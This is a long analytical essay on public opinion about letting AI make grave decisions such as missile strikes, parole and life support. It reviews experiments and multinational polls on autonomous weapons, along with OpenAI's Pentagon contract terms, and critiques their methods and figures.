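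OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than that sounds. It allows all lawful uses but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, citing Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to control each attack, so it's hard to say which weapons the clause rules out. OpenAI said the contract fixed the standards in force when it was signed, so that a later rewrite of the directive could not loosen them. But the existing directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass its review.

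OpenAI also relied on a technical limit. It agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This would keep its models out of a drone that flies without a radio link, because the drone couldn't reach the cloud. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for connected drones, or draw up the list that an officer approves in 20 seconds.

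## When people want a computer to make a grave decision

The Pentagon and OpenAI both promise that people will remain responsible for the use of force. Such promises are meant partly to reassure the public, on the assumption that it wants a person to decide and will be satisfied if one has a veto. Researchers began testing these assumptions around 2018. Most of their experiments concern non-military decisions, such as who gets a kidney or whether a prisoner goes free, but two of the best known involve missile strikes.

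### Eighteen decisions

Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues ran one of the early studies, *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), recruiting 98, 98 and 100 people in three rounds through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Two of the colleagues, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong, also worked on the kidney-matching program that learned from people's moral judgments.

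Each participant read 18 scenarios in which computers already make decisions or may soon do so. In one, a country is writing its constitution after a revolution and must decide how courts will sentence the guilty. Participants used a seven-point scale, from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans", to say who should make the decision and who would probably make the best decisions.

Kramer and colleagues open their paper with drone strikes, distinguishing a machine that carries out a strike a person has specified from one that controls "where the bombs fall". But they report no separate result for lethal force, so their figures don't show how participants felt about a computer choosing whom to kill.

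In the first round, participants leaned towards computers mostly for things they might already have heard of computers doing, such as keeping a car at a safe distance from the one in front or choosing which advertisements to show. The researchers therefore asked in the next two rounds how much people had heard about, or experienced, computers and humans doing each task. In the second round, people who were more familiar with computers doing a task were more willing to leave it to computers in 16 of the 18 scenarios, but in the third round this was true in only seven. People who were more familiar with humans doing a task tended to prefer humans in 11 scenarios in the second round and ten in the third.

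With 36 such tests in each round, chance alone would produce about two significant results, so the link is very unlikely to be a fluke. Its strength is much less certain, because the number of scenarios showing it fell from 16 to seven.

The only other consistent predictor was how good people thought computers and humans were at complicated tasks in general. The researchers also gave participants questionnaires on politics, empathy, disgust, appetite for risk and psychopathic traits, among other things. People who cared more about being moral favoured computers in the first round but not the second, and those who cared more about moral purity favoured them in the second but not the third. Inconsistent results like these are to be expected when researchers run many tests on small groups. Age made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

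### Why an override changed nothing

Before the scenarios, Kramer and colleagues told some participants that humans could override the computers' decisions and told others that humans could not. For a weapon, that would be the difference between having a person on the loop and having no human involved. This information had no significant effect in any of the three rounds, even after the researchers added reminders before each question.

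The evidence is too thin to conclude that the public doesn't care whether anyone has a veto. If the split was even, each half of a round had about 49 people. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.57 standard deviations, and many real effects are smaller. The question also asked people to choose between computers and humans. A computer that someone can override still makes the decision, so a veto gives people who want a human to decide little reason to change their answer.

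People do seem to care about oversight when they can choose it directly. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked a representative sample of Swiss adults in 2023 for the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including loans, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Averaged over the seven, 7% of answers were for leaving the decision to AI alone, 26% for an AI decision that a human always checks, 41% for a human decision with AI advice, and 26% for a human decision with no AI involved. AI decisions were nearly four times as popular with a human check as without one, although two thirds of answers were still for a human decision.

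Who can override the computer may also matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists giving users control over the output among the known remedies for algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to rely on a computer's judgment. With that remedy, the person relying on a forecast can also correct it. In Kramer's scenarios, people must instead rely on an unnamed human to step in, as a citizen does when told that an officer can stop a drone.

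### Four texts about kidneys

Kramer and colleagues tested whether familiarity changes people's minds by trying to increase it. They chose kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. Participants in the first study knew little about these exchanges and had been undecided about who should run them. The researchers could truthfully tell them that computers already ran some.

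Two groups, of 88 and 89 people, gave their preferences on six scenarios, read a text about kidney exchanges, and gave their preferences again. Every version of the text explained the process and mentioned that either humans or computers could direct it. One version added nothing else, one added that computers already directed some exchanges, one added that computers were believed to have higher success rates than humans, and one added both statements.

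Across all four versions, preferences about kidney exchanges moved 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale, about an eighth of the scale's range. (The paper describes a seven-point scale for the earlier rounds and doesn't explain the change.) The version with both sentences had the largest effect. Oddly, the version with neither came second, ahead of the two that gave some evidence in favour of computers.

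That ranking may not mean much. Only about 44 people read each version, and the results for the two texts were very close. In the combined data, the text about current use had a statistically significant effect (p = .022), while the effect of the text about success fell just short of significance (p = .062). A larger problem is that every participant read about computers running kidney exchanges. No group answered twice and read something unrelated in between, so we can't tell how much of the 0.49 came from the texts and how much from answering again or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

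Reading about kidneys also had little effect on people's views about other decisions. Preferences about prescribing medicine and investigating bribery moved by roughly 0.2 points or less, and the version that moved them differed between analyses. So reading about kidneys probably wouldn't do much to change people's views on weapons either.

### Use as a sign that something works

Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who read only one of the two sentences noticed that the other was missing. Someone who learns that computers already do a job, but not whether they do it well, might assume they don't. The researchers tested this on another 154 people, who all read the version with neither sentence and then imagined hearing more from an authority they trusted.

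When participants imagined hearing only that computers already coordinated exchanges, their preference moved 0.78 points towards computers. When others also imagined hearing that there wasn't yet enough data to know whether computers did better than humans, their preference moved 0.29 points towards humans, a difference of more than a point.

The researchers offer two explanations. People may assume that the machines work because they are in use, until someone points out that the data is missing. Or the sentence about missing data may raise a worry they hadn't had. The first explanation fits the rest of the experiment better, because a claim of higher success influenced people more than a claim of current use, and the claim of success had about the same effect whether or not the researchers pointed out what was missing.

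Kramer and colleagues conclude that these preferences depend on previous experience with computers in such roles and not on a person's values. They add that the more visible use of computers for weightier decisions "might in itself generate acceptance". The claim about values goes further than their evidence. They measured broad traits such as empathy and disgust but didn't ask participants whether a machine could ever have the right to sentence someone to prison. That belief could strongly affect people's preferences even if how easily they feel disgust doesn't. The prediction about acceptance is easier to check against later surveys.

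### A colonel and a computer

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked about killing. In their military scenario, a US drone over Baghdad spots a man who matches the description of a known terrorist, hiding in a crowded suburb. Depending on the version, either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire a missile despite the risk to bystanders. The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. About 240 Americans and Canadians each read one version and rated whether it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, whether the decider should make them, and whether the decider should be forbidden from making them.

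The first version described the colonel as compassionate and CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which alone could have produced the result, so Bigman and Gray ran it again without those descriptions. In a larger experiment with 485 people, they also varied the ending. For half the participants, the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. The table gives the average ratings for these and their other scenarios, from 1 (not permissible) to 5 (fully permissible).

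| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| The same strike, without the descriptions of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
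| Missile strike, good and bad endings combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

People didn't want CompNet to make the decision. But the gap for parole was about as large as the gaps for missile strikes, so these figures look more like a general reluctance to let machines make serious decisions about people than a special horror of machines that kill. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the same reluctance might extend to decisions without a moral side, which they didn't test.

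A successful strike raised the ratings of both deciders, and the gap between them did not change significantly. Participants still objected to the machine after it had made a good decision. This could reflect the dignity objection, but it could also reflect a reasonable worry that the machine had been lucky, since one success is weak evidence about the next strike.

In another of their experiments, on the child's surgery, participants instead saw success rates for the doctor and the computer. When both rates were 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. So for most of these people, better performance overcame the objection. The other 28% preferred the doctor even though, at those rates, 20 more decisions in every 100 would turn out badly.

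The result depended on participants seeing the two side by side. When they read about only one decider, a 95% success rate did not significantly raise their ratings, even though the researchers told them that doctors averaged 75%. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94. So someone who rejects a machine in a poll about machines alone might still choose it over a person who makes more mistakes. Bigman and Gray didn't run this comparison for missile strikes, where people may weigh accuracy differently.

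### Does the missing mind explain it?

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. They asked participants to rate how well each decision-maker could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. CompNet scored in the middle of the scale for thinking but barely above the minimum for feeling. In the first missile experiment, the gap in permissibility between the colonel and the computer was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for these ratings.

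This resembles the argument that only a being who understands what a life is worth may decide to take one. But the adjustment can't show what causes what, because disliking a machine's decision may also lead people to rate its mind lower. That seems to have happened to some extent, since participants rated the deciders as having more of a mind when the missile hit the terrorist than when it killed the children. The outcome isn't evidence of whether a computer can think or feel.

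A direct test also gave the explanation little support. Bigman and Gray played people a recording of the surgical computer, which either spoke in a flat voice or spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. Listeners thought the expressive computer had somewhat more feeling but were not significantly more willing to let it decide. The researchers suspect that people found an emotional machine creepy and that this cancelled out the benefit.

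*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Many of the experiments were about a man who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. Both English and Czech speakers approved less of switching off his life support when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept him alive, and in another experiment in which a conscious patient asked to die. These results are also hard to explain if the problem is simply that robots lack minds, because people should then approve less of everything robots decide.

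Bigman and Gray could answer that they asked who should make a decision, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether a particular decision was right. Someone may think a robot was right to keep a patient alive and still not want robots in charge of life support. Laakasuo and colleagues also treat these as two separate effects. They found that doubts about the robot's competence, and about whether anyone could explain its reasons, accounted for part of the lower approval. They report that none of their hypotheses held up consistently, and they call all eight experiments exploratory.

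The evidence is mixed on whether people are content with a machine that only advises. When Bigman and Gray let 100 people choose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 a doctor alone and four the computer. But Laakasuo and colleagues found that people approved less of ending life support when an AI had recommended it, even if a human made the final decision. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found across four studies with 2,604 people that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

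These findings are compatible, because people can prefer a doctor advised by a computer to a computer alone and still trust the doctor less for following its advice. If an army keeps an officer in charge of a list drawn up by software, that might likewise remove only some of the public's objection.

### Who gets the blame for a missile strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle et al., 2019) examined how people assign blame for a decision, rather than whether they would let a machine make it. In three surveys, people read about a dilemma facing a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would risk the life of a child, and calling it off would risk a terrorist attack. Many respondents were willing to judge a machine morally, and 72% were comfortable judging the AI this way.

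According to Laakasuo and colleagues' summary, participants blamed the human pilot more for disobeying an instruction to launch than for following it. They blamed the machine about equally whether it obeyed or disobeyed, and when it disobeyed, they blamed it less than a pilot who did the same. One plausible reason is that people see a pilot as a soldier who owes his superiors an explanation if he refuses an order, but don't think of a drone that way.

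People can assign a machine little blame for a choice and still oppose letting it make that choice. The participants were judging what a machine did once it already had the job, so their answers are compatible with the low ratings for CompNet. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that compares Americans' reactions to dozens of scenarios, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, a pilot who kills a child while trying to save others might get more credit for meaning well than a drone that does the same.

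People's readiness to blame a machine also matters for the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought blaming a machine made little sense, but if the public does so anyway, less of the blame may reach the people who sent it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which people were punished less for a bad result if they had handed the task to a machine rather than to another person.

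### When the decision is one's own

Hüholt and Szech's own experiments most clearly reverse the earlier findings. Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers actually paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could have another participant's choice applied instead.

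In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with representative samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Bigman and Gray's results would lead one to expect more people to choose the other person than the AI.

Bigman and Gray's participants judged someone else's decision, while Hüholt and Szech's faced one themselves and might have been glad to avoid making it. Hüholt and Szech think this is the main reason for the reversal. When the donation was real, 29.7% handed the decision to the AI, compared with 25.9% when it was hypothetical. The rate for the human alternative fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could use the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the money was real, perhaps because they were persuading themselves to trust it.

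The reasons people gave in the first experiment only partly fit this account. The published percentages work out to 13 people who handed the decision to the AI to be rid of the responsibility, and 12 who handed it to another person for that reason. But 30 chose the AI because they expected a better decision, and only one gave that reason for choosing a person. Hüholt and Szech would say that this expectation was an excuse, but it may have been sincere. The other person was a stranger with no special knowledge, and participants may have thought a computer could compare charities better.

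Even in the second experiment, more than 70% of those offered the AI made the decision themselves. Both options also helped children, and no choice could kill anyone. The experiment is still relevant to armies, because an officer with a list of targets is in a situation more like that of a participant with a donation to give than that of someone answering a survey. The public might want officers to decide, while officers might prefer to leave the decision to the software.

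Good arguments can also persuade people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendation did relatively little to sway people's answers to moral dilemmas when it came without reasons, but a recommendation with reasons swayed them about as much as social pressure from other people. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that participants preferred AI-written justifications to human-written ones in hard moral cases, though not when little was at stake. Together with Laakasuo and colleagues' finding about explanations, these results suggest that some of the resistance is to machines that can't explain their decisions, such as a drone that matches shapes against stored pictures. Neither result shows that people want an AI to decide.

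### Has wider use made people more willing?

Kramer and colleagues suggested that seeing computers in important roles makes people more willing to accept them there. If so, acceptance should have risen since 2018, but the best test in these studies suggests otherwise. Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and asked about 1,500 others the same questions in the summer of 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the surveys, and by the second one 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

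Over those 17 months, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI decisions rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of answers in favor of a human deciding without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Support for leaving decisions to AI alone stayed low, at 8% and then 7%. Only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for stopping a patient's treatment, the closest of the seven decisions to one about killing. Acceptance held roughly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education.

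The two surveys questioned different people, and other events in those months could have contributed to the fall. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing more AI makes people more willing to let it make grave decisions.

A narrower version of the exposure finding could still be true. Kramer and colleagues measured familiarity with computers doing a particular task, and trying a chatbot doesn't give people experience of a computer granting parole. Their last experiment also offers a possible explanation for the Swiss result. People were more favourable when they heard that computers already did a job, unless they also heard that nobody knew how well the computers did it. Much of the news about AI since 2022 has combined reports of its spread with doubts about its reliability, but no one has shown that this caused the change in Switzerland.

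The Swiss surveys end in August 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Later experiments asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that people have stopped objecting to computers making grave decisions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about kidney allocation, a subject on which Kramer and colleagues had easily changed people's opinions. Many hoped that AI could correct human bias, but most still wanted a human to make the final decision. One said that an AI without "the human element" would be the scariest thing.

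The kind of familiarity Kramer and colleagues measured will probably remain rare for autonomous weapons. People can watch a computer keep a car at a safe distance every day, but most will know autonomous weapons only from reports of attacks, and attacks that go wrong get more coverage than attacks that spare civilians.

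## Polls on autonomous weapons

The few hundred North Americans in Bigman and Gray's missile experiments strongly opposed letting a computer order the strike. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI more generally and found them much more accepting. Yet most other polls, including an American one from the same weeks, have found clear opposition to autonomous weapons. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked.

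### Six military uses of AI

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 adults each in Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Jungherr and colleagues chose uses that differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much they leave to the machine. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

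| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
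| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The autonomous system in the last row got the lowest rating in all nine countries. Even in Taiwan, where people accepted it most, it averaged 5.06, while the other five uses averaged 5.28 or more.

The paper gives the midpoint of the scale as 3.5 and reports that every average was above it. This looks like a mistake, since the scale runs from 1 to 7 and its midpoint is 4. Of the 54 averages, only the British rating of 3.89 for the autonomous system is below 4. Two pages later, the paper itself describes that rating as below the midpoint.

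The average can be above 4 even when fewer than half of people approve. Suppose 45 out of 100 people answer 6, 25 answer 4 and 30 answer 2. The average is 4.3, about the same as the American rating of the autonomous system, but only 45 people find it appropriate. Opinion was also more divided on the autonomous system than on the other uses. In the United States, the standard deviation of its ratings, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 1.97, compared with 1.58 for satellite images.

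The averages also leave out everyone who didn't answer. The share who said they couldn't assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who rated none tended to object more strongly to machines making lethal decisions and to see less benefit in AI. In Germany, 246 of the 1,000 respondents didn't rate the autonomous system. If they had rated it 3.5 on average, the German figure would have been 3.99 instead of 4.15, just below the midpoint. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers for their main analysis, but not for these averages.

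It is also hard to tell what people disliked about the autonomous system. Its description is the only one that rules out human intervention, but it is also the only one in which the AI destroys anything. Nobody rated a system that destroys enemy units after a person approves, so some of the drop in ratings could be a reaction to the destruction. The fairly high ratings for identifying targets are hard to apply to systems like Lavender and Maven, because the description doesn't mention whether anyone checks the targets, or for how long.

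### Who is more accepting

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people's views on military AI follow from their views on AI in general, a moral objection to machines making lethal decisions, or their views on military force. They averaged each person's six ratings into one score and estimated how each attitude was related to that score, holding the others constant.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for its military use. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of that belief went with 0.45 points more support. The figure was 0.17 for hawkishness, a readiness to accept military force, and effectively zero (−0.01) for moral objection to lethal autonomy. The last result makes sense given that five of the six military uses don't involve a machine that decides to kill.

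Moral objection was associated with lower ratings only for the autonomous system. Ratings of that system were 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation increase in objection and 0.74 points higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived benefits. Someone who completely agreed with all three of the survey's moral statements would rate the system only about 0.4 points lower than an otherwise similar person who was neutral about them.

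This is a small effect for a moral principle, but respondents who choose high numbers whatever the question may have hidden part of it. Ipsos removed 1,388 people who had rushed or had given suspiciously uniform answers, but milder cases would have remained. Two results that Jungherr and colleagues didn't expect fit this explanation. Support for the military use of AI was 0.10 points higher for each additional point of perceived AI risk, and also for each additional point of confidence in the international order.

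The researchers offer other explanations for the result about risk. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because rivals will have it, or they may regard AI as important for both good and ill. Both explanations are plausible, but respondents' habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern, and would also make moral objection look less important than it is.

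Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. Their survey took place only once, so it can't show that liking AI causes people to accept its military use. If liking AI does have that effect, support could fall as people come to like AI less. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. But in the nine-country survey, greater fear of AI was associated with more support for its military use, so a more worried public might not turn against military AI.

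Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. Someone who didn't trust Russia at all would score about 0.3 points higher than someone who trusted it completely.

### The earlier Ipsos polls

Campaigners have relied heavily on a different series of Ipsos polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) reports on 18,795 people surveyed online in late 2018. On average, 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Majorities opposed it in 22 of 26 countries. India was the clearest exception, with 50% in support and 37% opposed, and Israelis were evenly split at 41% each.

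The 61% average counts every country equally, so Hungary has as much influence on it as India. It is therefore not an estimate for the countries' combined population. In India, China and several others, the online sample was also more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population as a whole.

Living near a threatening neighbour doesn't reliably make people favour these weapons. In the 2018 poll, 74% of South Koreans were opposed, one of the highest figures, whereas Taiwan was the most accepting country in the 2026 survey. None of these polls included Ukraine, whose soldiers and civilians have more experience of armed drones than almost anyone.

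Opposition had been 56% in January 2017, when Ipsos polled 23 of the same countries. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the 2018 poll, took the rise to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". But opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together account for about two points of the five-point rise. Swings that large in under two years are more likely to reflect changes in the samples or translations than real changes in opinion.

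The question's wording may also have changed. Human Rights Watch says the 2018 poll revised it slightly, while Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) says all the polls used the same text. Opposition didn't rise again in the third poll, which surveyed 20,505 people in 28 countries around the end of 2020. It stayed at 61%, with 21% in support.

Ipsos polled people on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2024, surveying 20,025 people in 27 countries for Lex International. Its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method but gives no percentages, so it does not show whether the war in Ukraine had changed people's minds.

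In 2018, 26% of men supported the weapons, compared with 18% of women, and older people were more opposed. By the third poll, opposition ranged from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. In the United States, 41% of people under 35 were in favour in the first poll, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In the 2026 survey, however, older people were slightly more supportive of military AI. That result controls for people's views on AI and military force, which may differ by age, so both findings could be right.

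Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. In 2018, 66% of opponents, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Among opponents, 54% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would malfunction. So more people chose the moral objection, which better technology couldn't remove, than chose malfunction, which it could. But people could choose several reasons, and nobody asked whether they would still object to a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, most people accepted the computer once they saw that it did better than the doctor.

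### A lethal weapon or a defence system

Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It explained that these weapons could select and attack targets "without human intervention", unlike current drones, whose targets people choose. It then asked how respondents felt about using them in war. The 2026 survey instead described an "AI-controlled defence system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units".

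Someone could easily oppose the weapons Ipsos described and accept the system Jungherr and colleagues described. Jungherr and colleagues' word "defence" suggests that the other side attacked first. Their phrase "enemy units" implies that the machine has identified its targets correctly, and lets people picture tanks or drones, while Ipsos' "targets" could be anyone. Ipsos also mentioned a UN review, which hints that something may be wrong with the weapons, and compared them with drones just before the question, which draws attention to the lack of human control. Jungherr and colleagues listed their autonomous system with five milder uses, which may have made it seem like one more tool.

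Opinion could also have changed between 2018 and 2026. But the people who rated the defence system also rated how much they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is "morally unacceptable", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table covers the seven countries that were in both surveys.

| Country | Opposed in 2018 | Defence system appropriate, 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons unacceptable, 2026 |
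|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| France | 59% | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Germany | 72% | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| Italy | 58% | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 65% | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| UK | 54% | 3.89 | 5.52 |
| US | 52% | 4.31 | 5.15 |

On average, respondents in six of these seven countries leaned towards both accepting the defence system and calling lethal autonomous weapons immoral. Respondents agreed even more strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with average scores from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. So people in 2026 still objected to autonomous weapons when the question used that term. Opinion need not have changed since 2018 for them to be more accepting of the defence system.

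These answers may be consistent. Someone who pictures a machine shooting down missiles can approve of it and still reject machines that hunt people. Others may think an officer who switches the system on controls it, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. But a government wanting to field a drone like the ones at Bakhmut could cite the defence system's ratings as evidence of public acceptance, while campaigners against the drone could cite the moral statement.

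Comparisons between countries also depend on the question. Britain had one of the lower levels of opposition in 2018, but in 2026 it was the least accepting of the nine countries. Spain had more opposition than Britain in 2018, but in 2026 it gave the defence system the highest rating in Europe. People in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently, and Jungherr and colleagues advise treating the national averages as approximate. The system they described was defensive, and they expect moral objection to matter more for an offensive weapon.

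Asking about a ban produces still higher figures. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports a YouGov survey of ten European countries in which 73% of people wanted their government to work towards an international ban and 13% did not. But such a ban would also bind other countries, so the 73% may include many people who would oppose their own country giving up the weapons alone. For example, someone who would want their army to have autonomous weapons if Russia had them could still favour a ban that applied to both countries.

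### American opinion during the Pentagon dispute

On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Of those surveyed, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Support was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted the United States to research but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research.

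The American part of the nine-country survey took place in the same weeks, so a change in opinion can hardly explain why it looks more favourable. Morning Consult let respondents choose research without deployment, and about half did. This option suits people who are uneasy about the weapons but don't want to fall behind an enemy. On another question, 48% of Republicans said the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, while 34% wanted a ban. When research alone was an option, only 35% of Republicans chose deployment.

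Three quarters also agreed with a statement that resembles Anthropic's position, that AI isn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. That objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough, while the view that a human should "always" make the final decision sounds permanent. Since 79% agreed that a human should always decide and 75% that AI isn't yet reliable enough, at least 54% must have agreed with both. The poll didn't measure how many of them would still want a human to decide if they thought AI was reliable enough.

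Sixty-seven percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. Support was lower when Morning Consult set this against national security, with 53% saying AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and 29% saying they should have to give the military full access. The 53% figure is probably the better guide to what people would accept in a real dispute, because that question mentioned what the government would lose.

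Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard not much or nothing. Among those aware of it, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. The pollster's summary gives 47% and 29%, perhaps because those figures include people who hadn't heard of the dispute. At the time of the poll, the government had threatened a penalty but had not yet imposed one.

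Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about who should enforce limits than about whether a human should decide. Among those aware of the dispute, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans saw overreach. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support using emergency laws to force a company to comply (54% to 28%). Support for company limits didn't mean that people trusted the companies. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military, and 22% an independent review board, while 25% weren't sure.

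### Soldiers, cadets and AI researchers

Soldiers have more at stake than most poll respondents, since an autonomous weapon might save their lives or attack them by mistake. In 2013, YouGov polled 1,000 Americans about such weapons, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter described the results on the website Good Authority. A majority opposed the weapons, and opposition was higher among current service members, veterans and their families than among other respondents. The families of people on active duty were more favourable than the service members themselves, perhaps because they thought first about getting their relatives home.

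The evidence about serving soldiers is very thin, though. Fewer than 1% of American adults were on active duty at the time, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only a handful. The finding must come mostly from veterans and relatives, many of whom had probably never worked with anything like an autonomous weapon.

The poll is more useful for the reasons people gave, because they wrote them in their own words. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops or keep up with other countries. Hardly anyone made Arkin's argument that machines might commit fewer crimes against foreign civilians. Opponents wrote most often about humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Some feared hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant at home, and very few mentioned a robot uprising. Carpenter was advising Article 36, which campaigns on these weapons, when she presented the results, and sorting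 the comments into categories required judgment. Even so, the comments suggest that many people object on moral grounds without being prompted by a pollster.

Research on future officers has focused more on how they use AI than on whether they want it to make lethal decisions. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, for example, West Point cadets cared more about how well tested an adviser was than about whether it was a machine. The experiment doesn't show whether such officers would accept a thoroughly tested autonomous weapon or refuse to work with any, because a person always made the final identification.

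Researchers who could build the software have also objected. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. The public ranked military uses in a similar order in 2026.

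The survey of researchers dates from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. It also sampled people who had published conference papers, while a drone company can hire engineers who have never published one. Such a company may find recruitment harder if most researchers are strongly opposed, but it needs only enough willing people to do the work.

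## Experiments on what changes people's minds about autonomous weapons

The Ipsos polls did not show whether people who think machines should not be allowed to kill would still object to one that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Survey experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different information about a weapon and comparing their answers. If people oppose these weapons on a fixed principle, the information should make little difference.

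### Telling people that the weapons are useful

*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) describes an early experiment on whether the opposition in Carpenter's 2013 poll would weaken if people thought the weapons were militarily useful. Some respondents just gave their opinion. Others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or weren't more effective than other weapons.

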